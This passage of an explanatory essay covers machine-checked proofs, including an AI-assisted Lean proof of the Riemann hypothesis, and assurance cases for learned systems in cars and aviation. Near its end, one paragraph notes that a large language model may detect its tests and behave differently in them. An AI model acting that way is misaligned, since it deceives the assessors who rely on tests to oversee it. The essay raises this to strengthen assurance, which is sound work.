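*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) sets out the remaining assumptions. Set theory has to be consistent, and the compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions has to work. To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The verification is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in that kernel would matter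 only if the proof relied on that bug.

The official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several other checkers all accepted the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a run in which nanoda finished in under 28 minutes.

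### What people had to read

A kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by saying that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm because nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be worse, since the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

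The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

The exception for 1 exists because Lean gives functions a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave them undefined. These "junk" values can easily change what a statement means. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a library of formally stated conjectures, deliberately omits a version of the hypothesis for a related family of functions. Mathlib defines those functions by an infinite sum, which it sets to 0 where the sum doesn't converge. The obvious statement would therefore cover zeros that the actual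 functions don't have.

The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that a reader needs only two items in the released files to see what Alpöge claims to have proved. The other 175,185 support those two. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the one in Mathlib. Rubinstein also confirmed that the proof adds no assumptions to Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a Lean file can declare as an axiom whatever it is supposed to prove.

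The statements of other theorems take far more reading to check. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it.

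### Using only what the checker accepted

People can also go wrong by relying on something the checker never accepted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees a paper next to a file of checked code could easily assume that the code covers the paper.

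An output can also have effects before anyone has checked it. Lean files can run programs, so Buzzard put Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, before trying to compile it. In the Riemann case, the final checks ran on a plain export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them.

### "Simon says"

Tymoczko objected that accepting the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. At first the others can follow Simon's proofs, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone to survey, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in an argument. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" was the same kind of step. Whether to believe it depends on empirical evidence that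 the computer is reliable.

He was right, and anyone who believes the Riemann proof must likewise believe that the computers worked properly. But the evidence for this is now better. Appel and Haken wrote their program for a single theorem, and nobody had proved anything about the program itself. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, whose general-purpose kernel checked the huge case analysis. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists Gonthier's proof among the landmarks of formal mathematics.

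For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the files, and checkers written in several programming languages gave the same result. Human proofs also depend on fallible processes. Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, was accepted for eleven years. The Alpöge proof was unsurveyable when the communities certified it, but they still had excellent grounds for believing its conclusion. Claude's role was much like Simon's, but nobody had to accept the theorem on Claude's authority.

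### What mathematicians still don't understand

A few days after the release, Buzzard said, in a remark quoted by McBurnett, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. His second draft, which is 265 pages long, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It traces that inequality back to thirteen further assumptions and proves none of them outright. The Lean code establishes the inequality, but nobody has yet written a complete argument for it in ordinary mathematical language.

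Outsiders have a rough picture of the proof. According to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), it consists of one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages, but that Alpöge himself expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

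On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day with checks that included six kernels. Someone reading a line a minute could read all of it in about 160 working days but, like Beisbart's Susan, might still not understand why the theorem is true.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from, and that AI proofs like this one don't qualify. Their objection is about what a proof is for and gives no reason to doubt that the zeros lie where Riemann said, though mathematicians may well want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that meet this standard. A proof that people don't understand is also less useful for further research, because mathematicians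 use the ideas in one proof to find the next. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

### Shields on the road

Engineers use the same arrangement for machines that act in the physical world, as in the safety shield described earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues derived such a shield from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the machine's surroundings.

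Suppose that a second network in the car proposes changes of speed, and a written monitor can overrule it. A car travelling at v metres per second needs a distance of

D = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the rate of braking. If t is 0.2 seconds and a is 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and about 31 metres at 20. With an obstacle 25 metres ahead, the monitor would refuse a proposal to speed up from 15 to 20.

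The monitor allows a proposal only if the car will still be able to stop in time at the next check, and otherwise it brakes. If the car can stop in time at the start, it always can, because every permitted action preserves this ability and so does braking. This invariant, like the one for the scoring program, proves that the car never hits a stationary obstacle in its path, whatever the network proposes.

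The proof assumes that the monitor has the correct distance to the obstacle. If the distance comes from radar, the monitor can stop the car for a pedestrian whom the camera network missed. But radar can't detect whether a traffic light is red. To enforce "stop at a red light", the monitor needs a camera and something that recognizes lights, which is the task engineers needed a network for. If the monitor relies on the controller's own "red light" report, it will let the car run every red light the controller misses. A second recognition network helps only to the extent that it fails on different images from the first.

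A proof assistant doesn't have this difficulty because the file contains everything the kernel needs to check the proof. Rejecting a proof is also harmless, whereas a car whose monitor rejects an action has to do something else. Braking is usually safe, though not with a lorry close behind, and an aircraft can't just stop. A system that uses only accepted outputs must therefore have a safe alternative available whenever the monitor might reject one.

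### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to much more capable systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

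Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for a proof to establish much about what will happen in it. Even with perfect laws of physics, he argued, a model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and he saw no prospect of getting these soon for a system whose actions affect human bodies or whole societies.

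Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because it can be deliberately pessimistic and can allow for several possibilities when people don't know which is true. This works for some hazards, but it can also make a system too cautious to be useful. Suppose the car passes a row of parked vehicles, and the model assumes that a child could run out from behind any of them at 3 metres per second. If the vehicles are 1.5 metres from the car's path, the child could be in front of the car in half a second. To stop by then with the brakes described above, the car could go no faster than 2.25 metres per second, or about 8 km/h. The guarantee would hold, but few people would buy a car that drove past parked vehicles this slowly. A less pessimistic model would permit a normal speed, but someone would have to show that children don't break its assumptions too often.

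Since 2024 the British research agency ARIA has funded work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple designed. The greatest progress has been in writing proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. By Hales's account, Anthropic's system wrote the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Con-leche shows that AI can also write a useful program together with a proof that it is sound. A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to the proposal than it was in 2024.

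This does not answer Dickson's objection, because the zeta function and the rules of Lean both have exact definitions. For the car, someone would still have to measure how fast children run into the road.

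## How assessors combine the evidence

No single method establishes how often the driving controller will fail, but somebody has to decide whether a car that uses it may drive on public roads. Engineers in safety-critical industries usually combine what they know in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

As Rushby describes it, an assurance case starts with claims about which losses must not happen, or how often people will tolerate them, and an argument connects these claims to the evidence. Engineers can split a claim into smaller claims about parts of the system, and a supported claim about one part then serves as evidence in the case for the whole.

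The top claim for the controller might be that the car stops for more than 999 in every 1,000 pedestrians in its path in one named town. The smaller claims would be the guarantees described earlier for the network, the rule and the brakes, except that the network may miss up to one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. The manufacturer also has to claim that it tested the network on pedestrians and conditions like those in the town.

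Assessors also record doubts, often called defeaters, that would defeat a claim if true. For example, the people who labelled the test images may have missed the same half-hidden pedestrians as the network did, or the testers may have driven in July, when the schools were closed. The manufacturer can answer a doubt with new evidence, such as a second set of labels, or it can narrow the claim and keep the car away from schools until it has tested there. Unresolved doubts stay in the case, where the regulator can see them.

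Only the claim about the network's misses directly concerns the opaque part. The regulator must be able to follow the whole argument, but doesn't need to trace every calculation the network makes.

### Why the evidence doesn't add up

Suppose the manufacturer offers three pieces of evidence about the network. It has detected all of 2,995 randomly chosen pedestrians. A verifier has proved that tiny changes to the pixels of 500 images don't change the network's answer. Attribution maps for other images show that the network relies on the people in them and not on zebra crossings. If each piece of evidence has a 5% chance of being misleading, an assessor can multiply these chances to conclude that all three are misleading with a chance of one in 8,000 only if the three are independent.

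This is a mistake, because the three support different claims. The tests put an upper limit on how often the network misses pedestrians in the conditions tested. The proof covers only the immediate surroundings of 500 images, a negligible share of what the car will encounter. The maps concern the reasons behind particular answers. Adding the proof and the maps therefore doesn't lower the best supported limit on the failure rate, which is still the one in 1,000 from the tests. The three may also share a weakness. If they all used images from a collection without wheelchair users, none of them is evidence about wheelchair users.

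Different kinds of evidence work best together when one fills a gap left by another, as when the maps for the husky classifier suggested what to test. Rushby recommends thorough testing even of formally verified programs, partly because tests check the assumptions behind the proof, such as that the processor's arithmetic matches the model's. He adds that a failure in final testing calls the whole case into question. Even if it barely changes the estimated failure rate, a single failure shows that a process meant to remove every error has missed one.

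Combining proofs with failure rates was already awkward before neural networks were used in aircraft. DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, sorts programs into levels from E to A according to the worst consequences of a failure. It lists 57 objectives for level C, 65 for level B and 66 for level A. Engineers associate these levels with failure probabilities of about 10^−5, 10^−7 and 10^−9 per hour. Rushby asks why eight more objectives should make a program 100 times more reliable, and one more objective another 100 times. Most of the objectives concern whether the program is correct, so meeting them doesn't directly give a failure rate.

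His answer builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood's, that a program may be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long it runs. Assurance work can then raise the probability that the program is perfect. Since a perfect program doesn't fail,

P(failure on a random demand) ≤ P(the program is imperfect)

An assessor who is 99.99% confident that a program is perfect can therefore claim a failure probability of at most 10^−4. Rushby thinks this much confidence is feasible for a small, formally verified program. He would assign most of the remaining doubt to the chance that people formalized the wrong thing or left something out, and about a tenth to errors in the verification software. He bases this ranking on his own experience. The 99.99% is also a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, since nobody has built thousands of comparable programs and checked how many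 were perfect.

The pedestrian network will certainly miss somebody eventually, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the formula gives no useful limit. The case for the network's reliability therefore has to rest mainly on measured failure rates.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes learned components from the two most critical levels, A and B. For models trained without labelled examples, it initially accepts only level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience so far and that there is not yet an accepted way to show that an applicant has met some of the hardest objectives.

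The amount of testing required also supports a limit at level C, although EASA doesn't make this argument. By the 3/p rule, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for one year without a failure to support the figure for level C, 100 years for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

Below that limit, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs at a specified level, copes with new data and is robust. They also have to define the conditions it is meant for, which determine what data they must collect. After approval, the organisation keeps comparing the system's record in service with targets set in advance, which can help it notice when conditions have changed.

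EASA also asks for explainability, which it defines as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. The detail and timing depend on who needs the information. A pilot needs information she can use during the flight, while an accident investigator wants far more detail about how the system works internally and can wait for it.

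EASA treats understanding as valuable evidence, but accepts that a good enough safeguard can partly substitute for it. The agency anticipates that "the 'AI black box' may not always be opened to a sufficient extent". In that case, developers can add a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system, or let the crew switch the function off. These measures can make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for a missing safety assessment.

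EASA (2026) applied similar reasoning to software tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person also needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

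Formal proof is one way to meet some of these objectives. In the 2023 study *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. The study produced evidence about the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended, but concluded that the tools need to scale better. Bearings also suit this approach because engineers can state in physical terms what they expect of the network, which they can't do for detecting pedestrians in images. For instance, the estimated life should never rise as measured wear increases.

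SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, starts from the premise that people can't directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details back to what the system is for. The draft therefore covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment, and it can't be used for anything above level C. Within those limits, it equates safety with meeting set performance thresholds. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

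Performance at a threshold, like any failure rate, depends on the inputs used to measure it. Both approaches therefore rely heavily on the description of the intended conditions, so assessors should examine that description as closely as the test results.

European rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA (2026) released the latest version of its guidance for comment in June, adding symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, reports that it has a separate form of assurance for symbolic systems whose reasoning engine draws conclusions that no programmer wrote out. This fits the earlier finding that explicit rules don't make a large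 system easy to assess.

According to the same post, the draft would also allow a system to be assured one level lower than usual if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, except where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects. This is reasonable, since a system that prevents more accidents than it causes is worth having. But a lower level requires less evidence about the system, and the claim that it makes flying safer needs strong evidence.

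An assurance case for a large language model must also acknowledge that the model may have detected its tests and behaved differently in them. A developer can avoid some of this problem by basing its claims on restrictions around the model, such as limits on which files it can open, because these hold whether or not the model detects a test.

### When backups fail together

A backup is much less useful if it fails at the same time as the system it protects. Engineers once hoped to make very reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 demands, all three fail together only once in a billion. Rushby recounts that experiments, including one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, and theoretical work showed that engineers can't ignore the possibility of coinciding failures.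 They have largely abandoned the method in its simple form.

Failures can coincide even if the teams share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder for everybody. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 on rainy nights, when the car meets 1% of its pedestrians. The manufacturer adds a second network with the same record from another supplier. Even if the two networks' misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same pedestrian with probability

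0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.01² ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. An assessor who simply squared the overall miss rate of about 0.0002 would get one in 25 million. About 99% of the joint misses happen on rainy nights.

More generally, let θ be the probability that a detector of this kind misses a given pedestrian. The probability that two such detectors both miss a randomly chosen pedestrian is the average of θ², and

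average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the difficulty of detection differs between pedestrians. It is zero only if all pedestrians are equally hard to detect, so the chance that two similar detectors both miss a pedestrian is nearly always higher than the product of their individual miss rates.

Supporters of diversity can reply that the second detector should tend to fail in different situations from the first. A radar that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 whatever the weather would, by itself, miss about five times as many as the network. But if its misses were independent of the network's, both would miss only one pedestrian in five million, about a fifth as many as two networks would. The misses may not be fully independent, though, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may be hidden from both.

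Restricting where and when the car drives itself can help even more. If it does not drive itself on rainy nights, a single network's miss rate only halves, but the rate at which two networks miss the same pedestrian falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. This figure assumes that no other condition, such as a low sun, has the same effect as the rain. Checking it directly would take about 300 million encounters with pedestrians. Rushby makes the general point that joint failure probabilities low enough to be useful are too low to measure.

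Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid this problem for a complex system that has a very simple monitor. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the assessor thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the monitor's program is imperfect, she can multiply the two and claim one failure in 100 million demands. She doesn't have to assume that the failures are independent, because the calculation already allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails every time the main system does.

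The assessor has to consider whether one mistake could undermine both figures. If the same wrong requirement went into the main system and the monitor, both could regularly fail together. Giving this a probability of even one in 100,000 makes the combined figure about 1,000 times worse. This is realistic, since Rushby thinks wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The method also covers only the monitor's program, not its sensors.

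Established aircraft guidelines suggest that a level C system and a level A monitor can together meet level A requirements. This would suit neural networks, which EASA currently accepts up to level C. But EASA's 2024 guidance may largely prevent this arrangement, because it prohibits lowering the level of items inside the part that contains a learned model.

### Assessing the driving controller

An assessor could set out the case for the controller as follows, counting each pedestrian or red light the car meets as one encounter.

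| Component | Claim | Best available evidence | What stays unsupported | Helpful design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, "pedestrian" | Misses fewer than one in 1,000 | 2,995 random encounters in the town, graded independently, without a miss | Lower miss rates, and people or weather unlike those in the tests | Add a radar that can apply the brakes itself |
| Network, "red light" | Misses fewer than one in 1,000 | The same test with red lights | The same, and radar can't detect a light's colour | Have the lights transmit their state by radio, and stop at any mapped light that sends no signal |
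| Stopping rule | Orders a stop if the network reports either | A check of all four combinations | Whether this is the right rule, for example in an ambulance | Keep the rule separate from the network so that people can change and recheck it |
| Limits on use | The car drives itself only in tested conditions | Tests of the map, clock and rain sensor that enforce the limits | Conditions that nobody thought to list | Start with one route, in dry daylight, at low speed |
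| Fallback | The car stops safely if the radar detects an obstacle | A proof about the monitor's program, and braking tests | Obstacles the radar misses, and traffic close behind | Leave more distance and brake earlier and more gently |

The tests in the first two rows check each concept separately, not just whether the car stopped, so they would also reveal a reasoning shortcut that swaps the two concepts. With the radio signal, the car reads a message instead of recognizing a red light from pixels. Engineers can specify that task exactly, but somebody has to install and maintain the transmitters.

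The claim about pedestrians is far too weak by itself. A car that has to stop for 20 pedestrians a day would miss one every 50 days if it missed one in 1,000. Suppose tests also show that the radar misses fewer than one in 1,000. If its misses are unrelated to the network's, both will miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million times. At that limit, one car would miss a pedestrian about every 137 years, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would miss one every five days.

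A regulator might therefore begin by approving 20 slow shuttles on a single route. At the same limit, they would miss one pedestrian in about seven years, and their low speed would give the pedestrian a better chance of avoiding them. But the shuttles would need about 20 years without a joint miss to confirm the figure of one in a million. Until then, the figure depends on the assumption that the radar and the network fail for different reasons, and the assessor should record this in the case as an unresolved doubt.
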